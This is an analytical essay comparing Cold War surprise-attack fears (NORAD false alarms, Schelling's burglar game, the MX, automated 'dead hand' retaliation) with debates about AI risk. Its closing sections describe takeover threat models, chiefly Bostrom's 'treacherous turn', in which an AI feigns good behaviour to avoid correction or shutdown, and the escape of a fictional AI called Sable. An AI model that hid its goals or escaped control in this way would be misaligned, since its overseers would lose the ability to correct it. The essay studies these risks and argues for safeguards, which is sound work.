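Popular accounts of these nights disagree. Kimball (2019) writes that American bombers and missiles went on full alert in November 1979. But Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter in a top-secret memo that nobody had ordered a higher alert for any nuclear forces. He wrote that officers saw anomalies within a minute and judged the attack false in less than six minutes. Odom (1979) passed the memo up the chain in *NORAD False Alarm*. Brown had an interest in sounding reassuring, but he admitted that the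 fighters and the command plane had taken off. Sources also disagree about when an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, to report an attack. The National Security Archive has dated the call to 9 November 1979, and Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980.

The June alarms came from a cheap faulty chip. NORAD tested its lines by constantly sending a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip turned some of the zeros into 2s. NORAD's own screens stayed clear, and its staff couldn't see what the other command posts were receiving. At one point the Pentagon's display showed 220 land-based missiles as having already landed, according to the US Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter. Brown, who had found the system's performance reassuring in November, now called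 the situation "very serious" because the machine itself had failed.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not come close to starting a nuclear war, and the details support that conclusion. The satellites and radars showed no attack, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and displays at different command posts showed different attacks. Starting the bombers' engines was also reversible, and the senators thought it prudent.

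But the SAC duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers on *any* indication of attack, which makes sense only if an attack might come at any minute. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), a detailed reconstruction, criticizes SAC for sounding the alarm again on 6 June, when NORAD already knew about the fault, and for continuing it for 13 minutes after the conference ended. SAC later told its duty officers to compare NORAD's data, under most conditions, with the direct feed from the sensors, an easy improvement that could have come earlier.

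### The burglar downstairs

Schelling had analyzed this kind of problem long before, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling 1980, first published in 1960). In his example, a householder with a gun goes to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar simply leave. But each may fear that the other is about to shoot, or that the other fears *he* is about to shoot, and so on. It seems that even a small fear must keep growing until one of them fires.

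Schelling built a simple game to test this idea, and found that it fails for calm, rational players. Let peace be worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack *h*, and being surprised −*h*. If both attack, each gets 0. Each side also has a known probability *P* of attacking when it shouldn't, through irrationality or a mistake. If the other side intends to hold back, then:

value of waiting = (1 − P) − P × h

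value of attacking = (1 − P) × h

A side's own chance of attacking by mistake lowers the value of waiting but does not change which choice is better. Waiting is better whenever *P* is less than 1 − *h*. In Schelling's example *h* is 0.5, so the limit is 50 percent. If *P* is 20 percent, waiting is worth 0.7 and attacking 0.4, so both sides wait. Each can work out that the other will wait, so further layers of suspicion add nothing to the chance of attack. If *P* is 80 percent, waiting is worth −0.2 and attacking 0.1, so both attack.

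Force posture affects *h*. If a surprise attack would disarm the victim, *h* might be 0.9, and a fear of just over 10 percent would be enough to make a rational government attack. If *h* is 0.1, the fear would have to exceed 90 percent. This is RAND's argument for protecting the bombers, but it also counts against weapons that are especially good for striking first. Schelling thought a country might gain by visibly reducing its own power to surprise the enemy, or even by paying for the enemy's warning system. He compared the two sides to distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on the vault, and said that if one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one.

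Fear does compound if it makes people jumpy. The householder's hand shakes, the burglar sees it, and both become more likely to fire without deciding to. Warning systems can produce the same effect even when governments are rational. With the same equipment, a system set to miss fewer attacks will raise more false alarms. A frightened government will reasonably accept more false alarms, but this makes it more likely to attack by mistake, which gives its rival a reason to accept more false alarms too.

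Both sides end up in more danger than they need to be. In a symmetrical version of the game, Schelling found that the two sides would be better off agreeing to have no warning systems, provided that they value peace more than a successful surprise attack. Agreements to make the systems less sensitive would be hard to verify, because sensitivity depends partly on an officer's instructions, like those of the SAC duty officer.

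### Why a crisis is not an easier case

The planners assumed that preparing for a bolt from the blue would also prepare them for a crisis, which they saw as a less demanding case. This is true for submarines, and it is a large part of their appeal. But procedures for surviving a surprise attack are not necessarily safe in a crisis.

Tensions were low during the false alarm of November 1979, and *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright 2015) says this made people skeptical of the warning from the start. The same warning would be more believable during a confrontation. *NC3 and Crisis Instability* (Press 2019) warns that a government worried about its weapons may scatter them or switch on its wartime communications, and that the enemy may think it is preparing to fire. Scattering weapons can also mean giving more people the ability to launch them.

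If both sides are on high alert, the first to stand down may expose itself to attack. Schelling suggested that governments work out in advance how to stand down together.

Paul Bracken argued in his 1983 book on the command of nuclear forces that the larger danger was the tight coupling of warning systems and weapons. A disturbance in one part could set off actions in many others before anyone understood it. Each superpower's sensors also monitored the other's forces, so an alert on one side could trigger an alert on the other, which would seem to confirm the first side's fears. Bracken compared this to the mobilizations of 1914.

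The first problem occurred on a small scale on 3 June 1980. According to the 2023 reconstruction, NORAD judged the data false at 2:40 a.m., but the Pacific Command's airborne command post still took off at 2:51. It took off because someone had called a threat assessment conference. Hart and Goldwater believed the duty officer had called it to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat.

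There is much less evidence for the second problem, a spiral between the two superpowers. The Soviet Union kept most of its forces at low readiness, which probably helped to prevent such a spiral.

Soviet leaders also feared a bolt from the blue. In 1981 the KGB and Soviet military intelligence began a program called RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", to look for signs that the West was preparing a surprise attack. Officers abroad had to report signs such as lights on late in government buildings and unusual blood drives. According to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain, many of them reported alarming details that they did not believe. In Schelling's terms, the Soviets had made their warning system more sensitive and were getting more false alarms.

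Historians disagree about how dangerous this became. In November 1983 NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and the Soviets raised the readiness of some air units in East Germany and Poland. A 1984 CIA estimate concluded that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent war. A secret White House review in 1990 took the Soviet fear much more seriously, and some historians agree with it. Skeptics reply that RYAN was still being built in 1983, that the story relies heavily on Gordievsky, and that there is little evidence Soviet leaders panicked. RYAN is good evidence that fear of surprise attack can distort intelligence, but weaker evidence that this fear nearly caused a war.

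### Did the scenario sell the MX?

In the late 1970s American hawks warned of a "window of vulnerability". They argued that Soviet missiles would soon be accurate enough to destroy most of the roughly 1,000 Minuteman missiles in their silos. The surviving American weapons would be suited mainly to attacking cities, they said, so a president might give in rather than use them and lose American cities in return.

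The proposed answer was the MX, a large, accurate missile with ten warheads. In 1979 Carter approved a plan to move 200 of them among 4,600 shelters in Nevada and Utah. An attacker would need 9,200 warheads to put two on every shelter. The plan was very expensive and unpopular locally, and President Reagan dropped it in 1981.

Brodie had already explained in 1978 why the silos mattered less than this debate implied. Only about 23 percent of American strategic warheads were on land-based missiles. He expected two or three hundred of those missiles to survive even a well-executed attack with better missiles than the Soviets then had, and the bombers and submarines carried another seven to eight thousand warheads. Each of the three forces also helped protect the other two, because destroying only one would achieve little.

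In April 1983 a presidential commission under Brent Scowcroft, a retired Air Force general, reached much the same conclusion after considering how an attack would affect the three forces together. Soviet land-based missiles needed half an hour to reach the silos, but missiles from submarines near the coast could reach the bomber bases much sooner. If the Soviets launched everything at once, nuclear explosions at the bomber bases would give the president proof of an attack while the silos were still intact. If they delayed the submarine missiles so that everything arrived together, the bombers would have time to take off.

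Yet the commission also recommended putting 100 MX missiles into existing Minuteman silos, which were supposed to be vulnerable. It wanted to show national resolve and threaten Soviet silos in turn. It proposed a small single-warhead missile as a more stable design for the future. Congress paid for 50 MX missiles in silos, and the small missile never entered service.

Fear of a disarming strike distorted spending on the MX. It created much of the demand for a missile that, as deployed, did nothing to reduce the danger. An attacker could hope to destroy an MX's ten warheads with two of its own, and the MX was itself well suited to striking first, so in Schelling's game it raised *h* for both sides. The Cato Institute (2013) goes further, arguing that the case for keeping all three types of force exaggerated the Soviet threat from the beginning. That is too sweeping for the 1950s, when RAND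 found that the bombers were vulnerable, but it fits the 1980s better.

### Prompt launch after the Cold War

The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review kept some American forces on daily alert, with the option of launching them promptly. It said this gave the president as much time as possible to decide and kept an enemy from being confident that a surprise attack would work. The first claim has some logic, because missiles that launch faster leave the president more of the half hour before enemy missiles land to think. The president has no such deadline for using submarines that the enemy can't find.

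Frank Nuño, a naval officer, and Vaughn Standley, a nuclear scientist, defended the review in War on the Rocks. They argued that military exercises nearly always begin with a slow slide into war, so the people on watch don't really believe a bolt from the blue could happen. They warned that an enemy could exploit that disbelief with cyberattacks or deliberate false alarms. They wanted unannounced exercises and better sensors for detecting nuclear explosions. They also pointed out that even an unlikely event is a large risk if its consequences are bad enough.

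McDonnell replied by asking how likely a surprise attack is, how dangerous it is to keep forces ready for prompt launch, which risk is greater, and how a government should balance them. He thought the risk of a surprise attack was probably insignificant, because American submarines alone could destroy any attacker, but that keeping forces ready for prompt launch was "fairly risky" in light of the false alarms. Some of his details are wrong. For example, the 220 missiles shown in June 1980 were land-based, not submarine-launched. But he was right that the review had never compared the two risks. Training people to expect a surprise attack could make them less likely to dismiss warning of a real one, but also more likely to believe a false alarm.

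*The End of Nuclear Warfighting* (Blair, Sleight and Foley, 2018) proposed removing the problem by scrapping the silo missiles and relying on five new submarines carrying 640 warheads, with 40 bombers in reserve in case the submarines ran into trouble.

Washington has not followed that advice. The 2022 review kept the silo missiles on daily alert, though it denied that this was a "hair trigger" and said the country did not depend on launching under attack. The Air Force still has about 400 Minuteman missiles in silos and is developing a replacement, Sentinel, whose estimated cost had reached about $141 billion by 2024. In January 2025 President Trump ordered work on a national missile shield, later named Golden Dome, to defend against major powers as well as smaller ones. The shield might make a surprise attack less attractive to an enemy. But a shield works best against the few missiles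 left after a first strike, so Russia or China could also think it makes an American first strike more attractive.

### Comparing the two risks

Invented numbers can illustrate the kind of comparison McDonnell asked for. Suppose the chance of a surprise attack is 1 in 100,000 a year, and readiness for prompt launch halves it, removing a risk of 1 in 200,000. Suppose this readiness also adds a 1 in 50,000 chance a year of a mistaken launch. If the two events would do equal harm, readiness adds four times as much risk as it removes. Even if it prevented surprise attacks completely, it would still add twice as much risk as it removed.

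The posture would break even if the original chance of a surprise attack were 1 in 25,000, or if the added chance of a mistaken launch were only 1 in 200,000. It would also break even if a surprise attack were four times as harmful as a mistaken launch, though that is hard to argue if either would lead to a full nuclear exchange. Nobody can measure probabilities this small, and modest changes in the inputs could reverse the answer.

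Prompt launch can add less to deterrence when submarines are safer, but the risk of a false alarm stays about the same. If an enemy learned to find the submarines, prompt launch would become more valuable. Press thinks better sensors are making mobile forces harder to hide, especially for poorer nuclear states. Those states may have the strongest reasons to adopt prompt launch but the least money to spend on avoiding false alarms.

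## Do vivid worst cases get too much weight, and does AI strategy share the problem?

In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman ran an experiment on 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of US-Soviet relations that year. Both groups used a nine-point scale from less than 0.01 percent to 50 percent or more.

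The first group's average was 0.14 percent and the second group's was 0.47 percent, as Tversky and Kahneman (1983) reported in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. (These are geometric means, which keep a few high guesses from dominating.) The forecasters thus rated the longer story more than three times as likely as the shorter one, which is impossible:

P(break) = P(invasion and break) + P(break without invasion)

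The last term cannot be negative, so if the invasion and the break together have a 0.47 percent chance, the break must have at least that chance.

In some experiments of this kind, people see both statements and may sensibly read the shorter one as "a break, but no invasion". *Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, points out that this cannot explain the Istanbul result, because each forecaster saw only one statement. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people find it more natural to judge how likely a break would be *if* the Soviets invaded Poland, and that this higher number raises their estimate of both events happening.

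Adding a motive has the same effect. In another of their experiments, students ranked the possibility that a suspect "killed one of his employees" as more likely when the statement added that he did it to stop the man from talking to the police. Michaels complained that first-strike scenarios lack believable motives. He was right to ask for one, but a good motive will make the attack sound more likely even though the scenario then describes a narrower event.

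The Istanbul result does not show which group was further from the truth. The forecasters who considered only the break may have guessed too low because they could not think of a reason for one. If so, the Polish story partly corrected the kind of failure of imagination that worried Schelling. Tversky and Kahneman themselves thought scenarios useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that something is feasible, but they objected to using them as the main tool for estimating probabilities.

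They also warned that scenarios make an outcome seem more likely when it follows from a chain of likely steps than when it can come about in many unlikely ways. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a surprise attack needs six steps, each 80 percent likely once the earlier ones have happened. Its probability is 0.8⁶, or about 26 percent. If a war by blunder could start in ten independent ways, each with a 3 percent chance, the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, also about 26 percent. The attack would still tend to seem more likely, because each of its steps is probable and each blunder is far-fetched.

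A bolt from the blue has the first structure and inadvertent escalation has the second, so scenarios probably make a bolt from the blue seem more likely than it is. This is an inference, since the experiment did not involve nuclear planners. It does not weaken RAND's case for protecting the bombers, which did not depend on an attack being likely.

### Two surprise attacks for the public

In October 1980 KRON, a San Francisco television station, broadcast *First Strike*, a 48-minute film that argued for the MX missile. The first half dramatizes a Soviet surprise attack, with real military crews at real bases. Radar detects 12 missiles from the Pacific, and then 300 more. The attack lasts 34 minutes and kills eight million Americans, and the president surrenders nine minutes after it ends. In the second half, officials and analysts, including Paul Nitze, argue that the country needs the MX.

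The film's closing text lists the American missile submarines as destroyed in port or missing at sea. The surrender depends on this, and it is the least believable step in the story. But a viewer who has just watched twenty minutes of convincing military procedure could easily miss it.

Two weeks later, KRON gave critics half an hour to reply, with a retired vice admiral and the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky on the panel. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film that peace activists promoted, reused some of the footage, so the same pictures of crews and missiles now supported the opposite argument. The vivid detail had made the danger feel real but had not helped viewers choose a remedy.

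*Nuclear War: A Scenario* (2024), a bestseller by the American journalist Annie Jacobsen, begins with North Korea firing a missile at Washington for no stated reason. A second missile hits a nuclear power plant in California. The president orders 82 warheads against North Korea, faulty Russian satellites show more American missiles than there are, and Russia's leaders conclude that their country is under attack. The war ends 72 minutes after the first launch, and about five billion people die, most of them in the famine that follows. Jacobsen says she chose a bolt from the blue because it is what American defense officials fear most.

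Lawrence Freedman, a historian of nuclear strategy, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that "a less overheated plot might have done the job better". He noted that the ending depends on Washington being unable to reach Moscow. Peter Huessy, of the National Institute for Deterrence Studies, asked why a president would send missiles over Russia when submarines could strike North Korea without crossing Russian airspace. He also pointed out that war games show possible outcomes but are not predictions.

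These are fair criticisms of the plot, but the later part of the book is also the most useful. Jacobsen interviewed 47 specialists and former officials, and she explains clearly how little time a president would have to decide, how one person can order a launch, and how retaliation against one country can look like an attack on another. None of this requires a surprise attack. A single launch during a Korean crisis could start the same sequence, so much of the book's best material is about inadvertent escalation.

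### Letting a machine retaliate

Some strategists have used the fear of a disarming strike to argue for automating the decision to retaliate. Much of the work around that decision is already automated, including early warning, retargeting missiles rapidly, and using rockets to transmit launch codes to silos (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, 2019).

The Soviet Union went further with a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. Once switched on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to check for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and could not contact the leadership, it passed launch authority to a lower-level official in a bunker.

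Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who taught nuclear strategy to American officers, suggested in *America Needs a Dead Hand* (2019) that the United States might need an automated system of its own. Soviet bombers would have taken hours to arrive, but a land-based missile takes about 30 minutes, a submarine-launched missile takes about 15, and a hypersonic cruise missile might take six. Cruise missiles that radar can barely detect might also destroy command centers before a president could respond.

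Lowther and McGiffin considered four options. The United States could build forces able to ride out an attack, such as missiles on roads and railways. It could improve its strategic warning and adopt a policy of preemption. It could station weapons close to its rivals, so that they faced the same time pressure and became more willing to negotiate. The fourth option was an AI system that would detect an attack, then choose and order a response from a set the president had approved in advance.

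Perimeter waited for nuclear explosions and left the final decision to a person. The American system would act on its own assessment of incoming weapons, which would amount to launch on warning without an officer who might doubt the warning. Lowther and McGiffin acknowledged that AI had many failures, and that a system could not learn from repeated nuclear wars as a program learns from repeated games of Go. After their article met a hostile reception, Lowther (2019) stressed in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* that AI had been only one of four options. He said the original article's provocative title was meant to draw attention to a neglected system.

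O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, rejected the premise. Russia's new hypersonic gliders are slower over long distances than ordinary ballistic missiles, so they give a president more time. Cruise missiles launched near the coast threaten Washington, but Soviet submarines posed the same threat during the Cold War. American missile submarines at sea would survive in any case. He suggested mobile command posts, a presidential plane that can refuel in the air, or sealed orders for submarine captains to follow if the government is destroyed.

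O'Brien has the stronger argument. If a president has too little time to decide, relying on forces that don't have to launch immediately is safer than relying on a machine to respond faster. Lowther and McGiffin were right that command centers are vulnerable, but sealed orders or surviving commanders can address that without a computer deciding whether an attack is real.

A government might still want an automated system for other reasons, such as making its nuclear threats more effective. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) tested whether automation would have that effect. British respondents read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. The first version of the warning was ambiguous. Respondents then read an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon. In one form, Putin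 would decide whether to launch, and in the other, an AI system would launch automatically. Members of the public saw one form, while members of Parliament saw both.

The table compares the automated threat with the one under Putin's control.

| Respondents | Did nuclear use seem likelier? | Were they less willing to defy the threat? | Did an accident seem likelier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, 2023 | Yes, by about 12 percentage points | Yes | Yes, by about 13 points |
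| About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | Yes | No clear effect | Yes |
| 117 members of Parliament, 2024 | No clear effect | Yes, by about 9 points | No clear effect |

The two later surveys were a harder test, because they dropped a sentence stressing that a computer would make the final decision. The politicians put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 percent whether or not the threat was automated, yet they were less willing to defy the automated one. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates, or may have thought that an automated threat would give them a better excuse for backing down.

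These are modest effects in an imaginary crisis. The two researchers also told respondents that intelligence agencies had confirmed that the system was on, which a real government might not know. Even so, it is reasonable to worry, as they did again in War on the Rocks in 2026, that a state could build a dead hand to deter a surprise attack and then use it to bully its neighbors.

Governments have shown little public enthusiasm for the idea. President Biden and China's Xi Jinping agreed in 2024 that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. According to a Lawfare podcast, President Trump is not known to have rescinded the agreement. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that agreeing was easy because neither leader would ever have considered giving up that control.

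Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, considers the principle necessary but insufficient, because governments haven't agreed on definitions or on a way to hold each other to it. A president could satisfy it by taking six minutes to choose from a list of options that an AI system wrote, relying on evidence that the system selected. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, also see the danger mainly in crises, when current AI could speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information.

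### Sudden and gradual loss of control

Writers on AI risk disagree about whether people would lose control of advanced AI suddenly or gradually. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system with harmful goals behaves well while it is weak, because bad behavior would lead people to correct it or shut it down. When it is strong enough to win, it strikes without warning. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) tells a long story about an AI called Sable that escapes its developers' control and eventually destroys humanity.

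The slower accounts have no single moment of attack. In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano imagined companies and governments using AI to pursue whatever they can easily measure. The results drift away from what people want, until nobody can correct the drift. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that institutions serve people partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and that people lose this leverage as AI takes over these roles, even if no AI system plots against them.

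The sudden accounts look like the bolt from the blue, but that parallel is an inference, since these writers reason from the properties of AI and modern institutions rather than from Cold War planning. The two debates also differ because a nuclear war that grows out of a crisis can still happen very fast. The closest match to the nuclear critics' view is a second, more violent ending in Christiano's essay, in which many automated systems fail together, probably when a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster has already put society under strain.

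Yudkowsky's essay *Burdensome Details*, written long before the Sable story, warns against detailed stories. It applies the Istanbul experiment to futurists and recommends asking how anybody knows each detail. He and Soares reply that Sable is only an illustration. A person can predict that a strong chess program will beat a novice without predicting its moves, and they think extinction would likewise follow by one route or another. The conjunction rule does not refute that kind of claim. But if the story is only an illustration, it adds no evidence for the claim, and readers should judge the underlying argument without it.

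We can't yet conclude that the sudden case gets too much weight, because there is no record of AI takeovers from which to estimate how often each kind happens. The gradual accounts are less vivid, but they also require several things to happen together. In the version by Kulveit and colleagues, people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state, and none of the three corrects the others.

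The nuclear debate gives a firmer reason to be cautious about treating the slow case as a lesser included one. Testing models for escape attempts and keeping a reliable way to shut them down might stop Sable, but would do much less about gradual disempowerment, in which every system may be doing what its owner wants and shutting them all down would also close the banks and hospitals.

### Attacking a rival's AI project

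Fear of a sudden advantage could also start a war between governments whose AI systems are entirely obedient. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) explicitly draws the nuclear comparison. It argues that superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, could give one country a "strategic monopoly". Superintelligence might make a disarming first strike possible by locating rivals' submarines and mobile missiles, or by building defenses that stop any retaliation.

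A rival that expects this may launch a preventive attack, either sabotaging the AI project or striking its data centers. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. The American government also seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s, but the United States attacked neither country. Governments do sometimes carry out such attacks, as Israel did against an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

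*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes using the threat of sabotage as a deterrent, which it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction. But a government that retaliates with nuclear weapons after warheads have exploded can be fairly sure it has been attacked. Sabotage has to come before the rival's breakthrough, so the government must judge from intelligence how close the rival is and what it would do with the result. RAND had doubted that intelligence could settle a similar question about the Soviets.

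Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states make data centers more transparent, build them far from cities, and explain in advance how they would escalate. These measures should help, but a country that fears sabotage would still have an incentive to hide its project or hurry it along, and doing either would alarm its rivals further.

The motive for attack also depends on assuming that one country will reach superintelligence well ahead of the others, turn it into usable weapons before they catch up, and be willing to use them. Each assumption may be plausible, but leaders who judged the likelihood of all three together by how coherent the story seems would be making the Istanbul forecasters' mistake, and could attack a nuclear power as a result.

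### Where the nuclear lesson may fail

Brodie relied on the threat of retaliation and on human caution to prevent a surprise attack. Neither carries over easily to an AI system. Such a system has no cities to lose, it may have copies elsewhere, and nobody knows whether it would share human inhibitions. People who had lost control of it might have nothing to retaliate with.

The United States also had chances to learn from its mistakes. The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 did not start a war, and SAC changed its instructions afterward. If the first serious failure of a powerful AI system is permanent, its developers will have no chance to apply what they learn from it. Smaller failures may come first, but they will be useful only if they resemble the large one. The possibility of a permanent failure is a strong reason to take a sudden takeover seriously even if its probability is fairly low.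 The same reasoning applies to gradual loss of control if people notice it too late to reverse it.

Brodie also counted on some political warning before a war. An AI system planning Bostrom's treacherous turn would try to give no warning, because it would behave well until it was strong enough to win. A developer that waits for clear signs of danger may therefore act too late.

The choice between sudden and gradual risk matters less for safeguards that reduce both. Letting outsiders inspect AI systems could help with either risk, as could keeping people able to run essential services without AI. If a safeguard cuts both risks by a tenth, it cuts the total by a tenth, whichever risk is larger.

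Other measures reduce one risk but increase another. A government might hand the defense of its computer networks to AI because people react too slowly to a sudden attack, but this would make it more dependent on AI. Suppose this halves the risk of a sudden takeover but raises the risk of gradual loss of control by a tenth. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the measure is worthwhile only when the sudden risk is more than a fifth as large as the gradual one.
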